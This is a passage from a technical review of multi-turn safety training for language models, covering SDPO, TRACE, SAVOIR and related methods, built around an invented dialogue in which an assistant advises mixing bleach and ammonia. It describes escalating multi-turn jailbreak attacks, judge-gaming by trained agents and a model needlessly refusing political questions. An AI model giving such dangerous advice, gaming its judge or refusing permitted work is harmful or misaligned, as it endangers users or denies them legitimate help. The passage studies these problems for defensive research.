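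They also had people rate each reply as they chatted and then give the conversation an overall score. Ratings of later replies generally predicted that score better than ratings of earlier ones, possibly because people remembered the end more clearly. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) likewise found that later turns had more effect on conversation scores.

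This could bias conversation-level labels in favour of conversations that recover after a harmful reply. A rater who had just read reply A might score the mould conversation generously because it ended well, and the mixing advice would then lower the score less than it should. A rater who had to answer a yes-or-no question about danger after each reply would have flagged that advice before reading reply A.

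## SDPO: finding the turn that went wrong and restarting before it

A rater who judges a whole conversation can count a bad early turn against it, but the label doesn't show which turn was bad. *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025), short for segment-level direct preference optimization, compares segments of conversations instead of single turns or whole conversations. A model reads a conversation that went badly and picks out the turn where it went wrong. The agent in training restarts from just before that turn, and training compares a short stretch of the new conversation with the same stretch of the old one.

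### Two faults in comparing whole conversations

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called ETO to train agents for tasks such as online shopping. The agent attempts a task, and the DPO loss compares its failed attempt with an expert's successful one, from the first action to the last. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* introduces DMPO, which also compares whole attempts but gives early turns more weight. With five turns and a discount factor of 0.9, the first turn counts about six times as much as the last.

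Ma and colleagues find two faults in comparing whole conversations. First, when one bad turn spoils a conversation, training also makes the good turns in it less likely. If the assistant asked what surface the mould was on and then recommended mixing bleach and ammonia, a whole-conversation loss would penalise the sensible question along with the recommendation. Second, two conversations started afresh also differ in what the other speaker does. One may have gone better because the user happened to mention their asthma, which would make almost any assistant more careful.

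Song and colleagues had acknowledged that ETO treats the agent as if it went wrong from its first action, and suggested that GPT-4 could identify the bad action. But training on single actions worked poorly in their tests. On the shopping task, their agent scored 63.1 before either kind of training. It scored 67.4 after training on whole attempts, but at best 62.8 after training on single actions. They suspected that the final reward was a poor guide to the quality of any one action.

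### Building a comparison

Ma and colleagues tested their method on SOTOPIA, a set of role-playing scenarios in which two characters with private goals negotiate, compete or cooperate. GPT-4o scores each character from 0 to 10 for reaching its goal and from −5 to 5 for its relationship with the other character. The agent was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model already trained to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's conversations. It talked to a copy of itself and to GPT-4o, and every conversation with a goal score below 7 became a possible bad example.

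GPT-4o then read each of these conversations and chose one of the agent's turns as the error. The researchers had prompted it to pick a turn that was critical to the goal and left room for improvement. The agent restarted from the history before that turn and finished the conversation five times. The researchers kept the attempt with the best goal score, using the relationship score to break ties, and discarded the example if this attempt was no better than the original.

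Finally, GPT-4o chose the part of the new conversation that had made it better, starting at the turn where the two versions first differed. The software then cut a segment of the same length from the old conversation. This left out closing pleasantries and other turns that had little to do with the outcome. The process produced 1,019 pairs, and about 89% of the segments were three messages long. Since a segment begins and ends with the agent, these apparently contain two replies by the agent and one message from the other character.

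### Why the segments have equal lengths

Let *e* be the turn chosen as the error and *k* the number of agent replies in each segment. With c for the better segment and r for the worse one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=e}^{e+k-1}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_t^{c}\mid x_t^{c})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t^{c}\mid x_t^{c})}-\log\frac{\pi(y_t^{r}\mid x_t^{r})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t^{r}\mid x_t^{r})}\right]\right)\right]$$

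With *k* = 1, this is ordinary DPO at the turn where the conversation went wrong. The two histories are identical at turn *e* but differ afterwards, so the normalising constant *Z*(*x*) no longer cancels at the later turns. Ma and colleagues borrow a remedy from DMPO. They penalise drift in how often the policy reaches each combination of history and reply, which turns *Z* into a single constant. Each reply's reward then includes one β log *Z*. If the better segment has *n*<sub>c</sub> replies and the worse one has *n*<sub>r</sub>, the margin between them includes

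$$(n_c-n_r)\,\beta\log Z$$

which disappears when the lengths are equal. DMPO gets rid of it by averaging over turns, a step that Ma and colleagues say has no rigorous justification.

Their own derivation also has a gap. How often a policy reaches the second reply depends on the probability of the first, so their substitution should give the first of two replies twice the weight of the second, but the published loss weights them equally. Song and colleagues avoid the constants differently, by treating everything after the opening instruction as one long output. *Z* then depends only on that instruction and cancels regardless of length, but this derivation treats the other speaker's messages as if the policy could choose them.

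The experiments do favour equal lengths. The table shows goal scores when the agent talked to a copy of itself, which started at 7.81.

| Messages in the worse segment | Messages in the better segment | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (single-turn DPO) | 7.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| Same as the better segment | Chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 3 or 5 | 1 or 3, respectively | Model collapsed |
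| All after the error | All after the error | 8.19 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the collapse to the leftover constants, but the unequal number of replies could also explain it. When the worse segment has two agent replies and the better one has one, a model can improve the loss by making every reply less likely, and it can keep doing so indefinitely. With the lengths reversed, it can improve the loss by making every reply more likely, but only until the probabilities reach 1. The models collapsed only when the worse segment was the longer one.

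The last row of the table shows the effect of restarting without trimming. Comparing everything after the error gave 8.19, slightly less than the 8.29 that ETO reached with conversations started from scratch, so restarting before the error didn't help by itself. The restarted conversations were worse examples, because an agent that starts from scratch has more chances to do well, but they still gave better results once the researchers trimmed them to equal segments.

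### Scores on SOTOPIA

The average in the next table combines goal and relationship scores from conversations with three partners: the agent itself, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

| Training of the Llama agent | Goal, with itself | Goal, with GPT-4o | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.81 | 7.53 | 5.16 |
| Single-turn DPO at the located error | 7.95 | 7.80 | 5.34 |
| ETO, whole conversations | 8.29 | 8.02 | 5.45 |
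| DMPO, whole conversations | 8.28 | 8.00 | 5.43 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 5.63 |

A model trained to imitate SDPO's better conversations, without the worse ones for comparison, scored only 5.17. On the hardest scenarios, SDPO averaged 4.44, compared with 4.23 for single-turn DPO, 4.20 for ETO and 4.11 for DMPO. SDPO also scored highest with a Mistral model.

These results come from a single test run. Ma and colleagues say the scores are stable, but the comparison of segment lengths gives some reason to doubt that. Letting GPT-4o choose the length raised the goal score by 0.16 over a fixed length of three, although GPT-4o chose three in 89% of cases. Either the other 11% matter a great deal or chance can move a score by about 0.16, which is close to SDPO's 0.18 lead over ETO in the overall average.

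GPT-4o also located the errors, chose the best continuations and segments, played one of the partners and judged the final test, so an agent that had learned what GPT-4o rates highly would do well at every stage.

### The mould conversation again

If a developer applied this procedure to the mould conversation, with a safety score in place of the goal score, and the locating model picked the mixing advice, the policy would start again from the tiles question. In the invented two-turn example, the policy gives a harmful first reply 40% of the time, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of five new attempts would start safely. Training would then compare the diluted bleach reply with the mixture reply after the same harmless history. Because this compares first turns, it trains avoidance directly.

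In the better segment, the second reply follows the advice about diluted bleach, perhaps answering a question about how long to leave it on, while in the worse segment it follows the mixing advice. If the second reply in the worse segment was reply A, which gets the user out of the bathroom, the loss makes A less likely. Ma and colleagues list error-free turns in the worse segment as a limitation of their method, and A is such a turn. Training could therefore teach the model to avoid the mixing advice but make it worse at recovering after giving it. Segments with only one reply would exclude A from the loss.

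If the second reply was B, the loss makes B less likely but gives the model no example of what to write instead, because every good reply in the data follows a restart from before the mistake. To practise recovery, the model would have to restart after the mistake, as Self-ReSET does with unsafe reasoning.

He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PivotOPD*, trained agents to do both in simulated household tasks, such as heating an egg, where software can compute the shortest way to finish from any point. A *pivotal mistake* is an action that lengthens this route or makes the task impossible. When they replayed 72 failed runs by Qwen3-8B that contained such a mistake, 8% succeeded. Correcting the first mistake raised the success rate to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place but supplying the right action at the next two turns raised the rate to 58%.

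Repair worked almost as well as prevention here because a wrong move with an egg usually wastes only a few turns. The harm left after a quick correction, *c* in the earlier formula, is close to zero, unlike in the mould conversation.

He and colleagues also found that training a model not to make a mistake doesn't teach it the right action. A standard method, in which the model learns from feedback on its own attempts, cut the median probability of the mistaken action from 0.999 to below 0.00001, but the probability of the right action stayed below 1% at every turn with such a mistake. PivotOPD therefore has a teacher model name a good action at the mistake and at each of the next few turns, and trains the student towards those actions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way recovered from pivotal mistakes more than three times as often as one trained with the standard method.

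### When the wrong turn gets the blame

Three of SDPO's authors checked GPT-4o's choice of error in 40 pairs. On average, they judged 27 correct, 11 ambiguous and 2 wrong. Most of the ambiguous choices seemed reasonable, but the checkers couldn't tell whether they were the best. Of the errors that GPT-4o located, 78% were in the agent's first or second reply.

Models do much worse at this in long agent runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Zhang and others of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) used another set of long runs, in which a model that only read the transcript found the decisive step 2% to 4% of the time and a more structured method found it 28% to 31% of the time. The teacher models used by He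 and colleagues did better with household tasks, where at least one of their guesses fell within one turn of the true mistake in 77.8% of failed runs.

These tests also use stricter definitions than SDPO. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) counts only the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. In the mould conversation, that step is the mixing advice. The criterion in SDPO's prompt, a critical turn with room for improvement, fits reply B just as well.

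If GPT-4o picked reply B, the policy would restart from the user's message about stinging eyes, and the result would be an ordinary final-turn preference that trains recovery. The pipeline usually wouldn't detect the mistake, because with an 80% chance of a harmful reply at that point, at least one of five attempts would still be safe 67% of the time, and the new conversation would count as an improvement.

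It is also hard to detect when GPT-4o blames a turn before the mistake, such as the harmless question about the surface. If the original conversation and the five new ones were equally good on average, the best of the five would beat the original five times out of six by luck alone (ignoring ties). The real rate would be higher because the originals were low scorers. The resulting training pair would rank the harmless question below whatever the agent happened to write in its place. Ma and colleagues count 1,202 located errors and 1,019 finished pairs, so the best new conversation apparently beat the original about 85% of the time.

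Some conversations have no single turn where they went wrong. An attacker might ask which cleaners react, then which reactions give off gas, and then for quantities, with each answer only slightly worse than the last. SDPO would select one answer as the error and leave the earlier ones in the shared history, where the loss doesn't apply to them. A developer could repeat the procedure on the new conversations, but each would still begin with those earlier answers unless the locating model eventually selected one of them.

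Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, studied conversations with several errors. In their main test, an assistant plays a form of Twenty Questions and sometimes misinterprets an answer, which rules out the correct object. After a wrong guess, their method, Loci, works out which interpretations would have to be wrong for each object the user might have meant. It scores each interpretation by the total probability of the objects that interpretation excludes, so one object can make several turns more suspect.

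When failed games averaged 1.26 errors, Loci did about as well as a method that assumes exactly one. When they averaged 2.70, Loci's top guess was a real error 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the other method. After a failure, an assistant that used Loci to find the errors needed about 10 more interactions to reach the right answer, while one that restarted from scratch needed 64.

In freer conversations, Morosini and colleagues asked the model that had made the errors to find them. Recovery took 41% fewer interactions on average when Loci selected the suspected errors instead. A developer might therefore get better results by using a separate model to find the errors, as Ma and colleagues did. Loci can't easily be applied to harmful advice, because it needs a complete list of what the user might have meant.

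### Sharing the credit among all the turns

A developer can also give every turn its own reward instead of singling out one bad turn. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) has a language model read a finished conversation and divide the final score among the agent's turns. An agent trained this way reached a goal score of 7.17 on SOTOPIA's hardest scenarios.

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the shares from simulated conversations. It rebuilds the history with only some of the agent's turns, continues the conversation twice from there, and averages the scores. A turn's share is its *Shapley value*, the average amount it adds to that score over all possible orders of adding the turns to the history.

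Suppose the mixing advice alone is worth −10, reply A alone is worth 0, and both together are worth −4, compared with 0 for neither. The mixing advice adds −10 if it comes first and −4 if it joins after A, so its Shapley value is the average, −7. Reply A adds 0 if it comes first and 6 if it joins after the mixing advice, so its value is 3. Dividing the total of −4 evenly would penalise both turns by 2, whereas with Shapley values reply A gets credit for reducing the harm.

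A later step loses some of that information, because Feng and colleagues rescale the values within each conversation so that the worst turn gets 0 and the best gets 10. The mixing advice would get 0, but so would the least useful turn of a good conversation. In their worked example, a friendly closing line gets 0.

SAVOIR scored 7.18 on the hardest scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, compared with 6.68 for Sotopia-RL when Feng and colleagues re-ran it. The original Sotopia-RL figure was 7.17, so the size of the gain depends on whether the re-run was a fair test.

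Testing alternatives at every turn soon takes a lot of compute. Trying five replies at each of four turns, and continuing from all of them, produces 625 conversations. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional-support dialogue, avoids this growth by combining a score for each turn with the total of the scores that follow it.

Signals from inside the model take less compute, but they can score recovery as error. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a step in a tool-using task was correct. After a flawed history, classifiers using the model's hidden states (its internal representation of the text) did no better than chance, and tended to rate steps that continued the error above steps that repaired it. Used as a reward, such a classifier could penalise reply A for contradicting the mixing advice. Classifiers using the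 model's attention patterns did better, so *PAIR* combined the two.

### Ten turns at a time

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSess*, also compare segments that start from a shared history, but they don't look for an error. To train a role-playing model, they had two chat models continue the same conversation for ten turns each. A model judge picked the better segment, and the next pair of segments continued from it, up to 50 turns. The histories therefore tended to improve, unlike those in Anthropic's red-team data. Using fixed ten-turn segments avoids the risk of misidentifying the turn that went wrong, but when a segment loses because of one bad reply, training can also make its nine good replies less likely.

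People rated the starting model 3.32 on average, and training changed this only slightly. DPO on single turns lowered the rating to 3.22, and training on ten-turn segments raised it to 3.37. A version that generated new conversations during training and rewarded every turn according to the whole conversation reached 3.35.

The automatic judge ranked the two session-level versions the other way round, giving 4.46 to the model trained on fresh conversations and 4.28 to the one trained on stored segments. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on fresh conversations made the model more likely to learn the judge's quirks. The published SDPO scores all come from GPT-4o, so a similar effect could have influenced them.

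## Whether training on one turn changes behaviour on others

Training on whole conversations takes extra work because a person or a model has to play the user. A developer could avoid that work if training on opening requests also made later replies safer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TRACE* by training models only on single requests with no earlier turns, then attacking the trained models over several turns. This is the reverse of the question the mould comparison raises, which is whether training on a late reply changes the first one.

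### Equal losses, different conversations

Li and colleagues prove that a low preference loss on fixed histories does not limit how much harm a model can do over a conversation. The loss depends only on how the policy responds to the prompts in the training set. If an attacker's first message is longer than all of those prompts, no history in the attack can be a training prompt, because every history contains that message. Two policies can therefore respond identically to the training prompts, and so have the same loss, even though one gives no harmful replies in an attack of *T* turns and the other gives *T*.

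A policy stored as a table could easily behave like the second policy. A network probably wouldn't, because it uses the same parameters for every turn, but the loss doesn't rule it out. The proof also covers training on multi-turn dialogues, since any dataset is finite and the attacker only has to write a message longer than any in it.

If each turn has at least a 5% chance of producing a harmful reply when no earlier reply was harmful, a ten-turn conversation has at least a 40% chance of containing one. A low loss can also hide the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues described, because a policy can widen the gap between a refusal and a harmful reply without limit by making only the harmful reply's first word less likely.

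### When suppression carries over

The positive result gives conditions under which training on single requests does limit harm in later turns. Let *R*<sub>T</sub> be the expected number of harmful replies when someone attacks the trained model for *T* turns. Then

$$R_T \le \big[\,1-\rho\,(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta})\,\big]\,B + L$$

The risk budget *B* is an expected sum of probabilities, one for each relevant position in the attacker's conversations with the trained model. Each is the probability that the original model would have written an unsafe token next.

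The share of the budget that training reaches is ρ. A position counts towards ρ if the training data contains a harmful request with the same intent and training has suppressed the harmful reply to that request. The strength of the suppression is Δ, which means that unsafe tokens at the trained position are at most *e*<sup>−Δ</sup> times as likely as before.

Some of this suppression may not carry over from the trained request to the conversation, and ε limits the loss. The trained model can be up to *e*<sup>ε</sup> times as likely to write something unsafe in the conversation as after the bare request. The original model can be less likely to do so by up to the same factor, which is why ε appears twice. *L* is leakage, the total rise in unsafe probability at positions that training didn't reach.

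Suppose training covers half the budget and makes unsafe tokens ten times less likely in that half, and the two transfer factors are each 2. The covered half then shrinks to 40% of its size, so the whole budget falls by 30%, before accounting for leakage. Suppression of less than fourfold would not guarantee any reduction, and even perfect suppression could remove only half the budget.

Flawed histories could make ε large. A bare request for the bleach-and-ammonia recipe may have the same intent as a conversation in which the assistant has already supplied it, but models tend to continue what is in their history. Li and colleagues say that ε has to account for such differences, and give the example of a prompt full of demonstrations. A model that is well protected in clean conversations could therefore be poorly protected after its own first mistake.

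The bound also doesn't prove that training improved on the original model. *B* is calculated from the original model's probabilities in the trained model's conversations, but an attacker who adapts would have said different things to the original. Suppose the original gives one harmful reply per attack in its own conversations. The trained model refuses the attacker's early requests, so the attacker tries subtler ones, which the original would have handled worse, and *B* comes to 3. A 30% reduction lowers the bound to 2.1, so the trained model could still give more than twice as many harmful replies per attack as the original.

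*B* adds up probabilities over individual tokens, so it can exceed the number of turns, *T*. The bound may then be weaker than the obvious fact that *T* turns contain at most *T* harmful replies. Li and colleagues point out both limitations. They didn't estimate ρ, Δ, ε or *L* for any model, so the evidence that training carries over comes from their attacks, not the theorem.

### Weighting the words of a refusal

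The training data consists of 400 harmful requests, each with a safe reply and a harmful one. The safe replies are mostly brief refusals, with a median length of 14 words.

TRACE gives the words of a refusal different weights. It compares the original model with a copy from which someone has removed the internal direction associated with refusing. If *r*<sub>j</sub> is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for word *j*, the weight depends on

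$$G_j = r_j + \lambda\,G_{j+1}$$

with λ set to 0.5, so each word also gets credit for what follows. In "I cannot help", suppose "I" scores 1, "cannot" scores 1.5 and "help" scores 0. The totals are 1.75 for "I" and 1.5 for "cannot", so the word that opens the refusal gets the most weight. Unlike DPO, this part of the loss rewards the refusal for becoming more likely in itself, and not only relative to the harmful reply.

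TRACE selects up to ten positions in the harmful reply where the current policy most favours the harmful text, compared with the original model. It then tries to make that text and some likely alternatives less probable. A second theorem links this step to the bound, but only if every unsafe alternative the step targets becomes less likely, which the loss doesn't guarantee. A penalty on the size of the gradient is meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

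### Five models and seven attacks

Li and colleagues tested five open models with seven kinds of multi-turn attack. Five of the attacks adapt to the model's replies, and two replay fixed user messages. The table gives the average success rate across all seven attacks.

| Model | Original | DPO | W-DOOR | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.3% | 59.0% | 53.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 59.3% | 27.1% |
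| Qwen 3.5 9B | 56.4% | 55.0% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 59.9% | 55.6% | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 47.1% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 34.4% |
| Average | 57.1% | 57.4% | 52.8% | 29.0% |

The paper's headline result is a fall from 52.81% to 28.98%. The first figure is the average for W-DOOR, an earlier method that also weights individual tokens, not the rate for the original models. Using the best competing method for each model instead gives a starting point of 51.88%. On the two largest models, W-DOOR ran without its token weights or the ordinary data that normally protects general ability.

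Some of the published figures look like copying errors. The original Llama and the original Qwen 3.5 27B have identical results on all seven attacks, and W-DOOR's results for Llama and Qwen 3.6 27B match on six. The averages are therefore approximate, but TRACE had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack, usually by a wide margin.

Every method in the table trained on the same 400 pairs. Plain DPO left the average unchanged, and on Qwen 3.6 27B every method except TRACE made the model easier to attack. So training on first replies can make later ones safer, but it often doesn't. Much of the difference between methods seems to come from weighting the refusals. Adding that weighting to DPO lowered Llama's rate from 58.9% to 41.3%, and removing it from TRACE raised the rate from 27.1% to 50.4%.

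An attack counts as successful if any reply in the conversation is harmful, even if the model refuses later. The tests therefore show that TRACE's models more often get through an attack without giving a harmful reply, but they don't measure whether the models recover better after giving one. The training offers little reason to expect better recovery, because a 14-word refusal doesn't help someone who has already breathed in the gas.

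After training, scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by at most 1.23 points. Refusals of safe prompts rose more. Llama refused 17.2% of XSTest's safe prompts after training, up from 5.5%. With a weaker gradient penalty, it refused 12.2%, about the same as W-DOOR's 11.8%, but attacks succeeded only 31.3% of the time, compared with 59.3% for W-DOOR. More frequent refusal therefore can't fully explain why fewer attacks succeeded. XSTest uses single messages, so it doesn't measure needless refusals in the middle of a conversation. In one printed example, a model lists common criticisms of political leaders, then refuses to say which apply to the current president because that would be "illegal or harmful".

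The results also depend heavily on the settings. Raising the limit on positions in the harmful reply from ten to twenty increased Llama's attack success rate from 27.1% to 46.6%. Li and colleagues chose the settings by testing Llama on the same attacks they report, so the other four models, which used similar settings, are a fairer test.

### Predicting what the user will type

Training on the assistant's replies can change a model's predictions of what the user will write. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, used a test that Anthropic had tried on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks they request, one harmless and one harmful, and the text ends just before the result. A neutral predictor would give heads and tails equal probability.

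Models with only pretraining came close to that. Most of the chat models favoured whichever side led to the harmless task. Qwen 2.5 14B gave that side about 83% and Llama 3.1 8B about 54%. Each pair of tasks appeared in both orders and with both assignments of heads and tails, so a bias towards the word "heads" can't explain the result.

Standard training masks the user's messages, so no loss term targeted this effect. In Olmo 3.1, whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage, the effect appeared when DPO trained the chat model on pairs of chat replies. It never appeared in the version of Olmo 3 built for reasoning, where the DPO pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning. The effect seems to depend more on what the labels reward than on the use of DPO.

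The effect can also go the other way. Nguyen tested versions of Llama that other researchers had fine-tuned on harmful advice. The user messages in the training data were ordinary, and the loss was computed only on the assistant's replies. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model gave the harmless side only about 42%. If these models had only learned what users are like, safety data full of harmful requests should have made them expect the harmful task. Nguyen concludes that the predictions follow the assistant's own preferences. Across pairs of tasks, those preferences also varied with the size of the effect.

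This is direct evidence that training on one kind of turn changes a network's predictions on turns outside the loss. An earlier assistant turn has more in common with the trained reply than a user's message does, so training on replies A and B could well affect the mixing advice. But the coin test doesn't measure that effect, and the Llama results suggest that its direction depends on what the training rewards.

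### Safety training on whole dialogues

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of single-turn and multi-turn safety data in *SaFeR-Steer*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles images and text, and measured how many multi-turn conversations met a strict safety standard.

| Training data | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
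| Single turns | 21.8% | 17.1% |
| Multi-turn dialogues | 41.6% | 55.5% |

The untrained model scored 12.6%. Single-turn training helped slightly in conversation, but further single-turn training with reinforcement learning made the model worse there. Part of the advantage of training on dialogues may come from the amount of data, because each dialogue in the fine-tuning set has about six turns and so provides about six replies to learn from.

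Multi-turn training also raised the model's safety on single requests from 48.3% to 81.8%. This isn't clear evidence that training on later turns improved first replies, since every dialogue includes a first reply and the model trained on those directly.

The fine-tuning dialogues contain no flawed histories, because Hu and colleagues kept a dialogue only if every reply passed a safety check. Flawed histories can arise during reinforcement learning, when the model in training writes its own replies to another model's attacks. The reward for a conversation is a weighted average of its worst turn's score and its mean score. With equal weights and scores of 0 or 1, two safe replies earn 1, a harmful reply followed by a safe one earns 0.25, and two harmful replies earn 0. After a harmful first reply, a safe second reply therefore raises the reward by 0.25, but the total is still 0.75 lower than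 if both replies had been safe. This reward corresponds to a large *c* in the earlier formula.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, also filtered their 11,270 dialogues, keeping only those that several model judges all approved for safety and consistency. Their method samples eight attempts at each turn and gives more weight to turns where some are safe and others aren't. The formula multiplies the variance of the safety scores by a factor that is larger for unsafe turns. If all eight attempts are harmful, the variance is zero, so the turn gets the lowest possible weight. The paper says the second factor handles this case, but multiplying it by zero removes its effect. Training would therefore give the least weight to turns where the model always continues its own harmful advice, even though those are the turns where it most needs to learn to recover.

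On eight-turn conversations, this multi-turn training cut a Qwen model's attack success rate from 48.9% to 28.1%. SPA-VL, which uses single-turn data, cut it to 30.9%. But judges found SPA-VL's replies more helpful than the original model's only 33% of the time, compared with 63% for the multi-turn method. Single-turn training can apparently make later turns safer by making the model less helpful throughout.

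The choice of dialogues also matters. In *X-Teaming* (2025), multi-turn attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against a Llama model trained on 14,000 conversations from the paper's own safety set, compared with 29.0% for one trained on an older set, SafeMTData. On a test of single adversarial requests, the rates were 23.7% and 27.3%, compared with 25.8% for the baseline, so training on the older set didn't lower the success rate of single requests.

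TRACE's result on Llama, 27.1%, looks similar, but the attacks were different. Li and colleagues compared TRACE with X-Boundary, a method normally trained on dialogues. *X-Boundary* (2025) builds its multi-turn defence set from SafeMTData, pairing harmful conversations with refusals, and for fine-tuning and DPO it adds two ordinary examples for each defensive one. In the comparison, however, they trained X-Boundary on the same 400 single requests as the other methods. The experiments therefore don't show whether TRACE can replace multi-turn training or only does better than other single-turn methods.

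*MUSE* (2025) comes closest to training on final-turn preferences with flawed histories. It saves conversations from simulated attacks and has the model rewrite its unsafe replies to be safer, both at the end of successful attacks and at risky earlier points. Each preference pair keeps its full history, so the dataset, like the conversations in *MTSA*, can train the model both to avoid unsafe replies and to recover after giving them.

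### How many flawed histories to include

A developer training on final-turn preferences would want to know what share of the conversation histories should contain harmful assistant turns. A search found no experiments that vary this share and measure the effect on later behaviour.

Kim and colleagues made matched versions of tool-using conversations, one clean and one with a single earlier assistant turn replaced by an error. Someone could mix the two versions in any proportion, although the errors are task mistakes, not harmful advice. The share of flawed conversations might not need to be large. In *TurnWise*, synthetic multi-turn conversations improved general conversational ability even when they made up less than 5% of the preference data, but that study wasn't about safety or flawed histories.

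The closest experiments vary flaws within a single reply. In the RECAP experiments, Peng and colleagues got the safest models by planting unsafe reasoning for only some of the harmful requests. Planting it for a larger share of them also made the model less helpful on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Safety generally improved as the planted text grew to 500 words, but declined at 700.

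Early in training, plain reinforcement learning did better than RECAP on requests without planted text, but RECAP later overtook it. A short experiment could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about whether recovery practice helps on such requests.

Other work only compares training on some flawed openings with training on none. *STAR-S* (2026) reports that removing flawed reasoning from its training data led to more unsafe answers under attack. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) planted errors in 20% of the worked solutions used to train small models on multiplication and sudoku, but this failed to elicit self-correction. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) makes the share of flawed openings adjustable in reinforcement learning on maths problems.

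*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) covers the widest range of training mixtures. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on data in which between 10% and 90% of the examples showed self-correction. They then disturbed the model's internal activity as it wrote, adjusting the disturbance so that first attempts were equally hard for every version. The remaining differences between versions therefore mostly reflect how well each recovers from a bad first attempt rather than how well it avoids one.

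The model stopped and tried again more often when its training data contained more self-correction examples, but the share of retries that improved on the first attempt stayed the same. If flawed dialogue histories worked the same way, adding more of them might teach a model to apologise for the mixing advice more often without making it better at telling the user what to do next.
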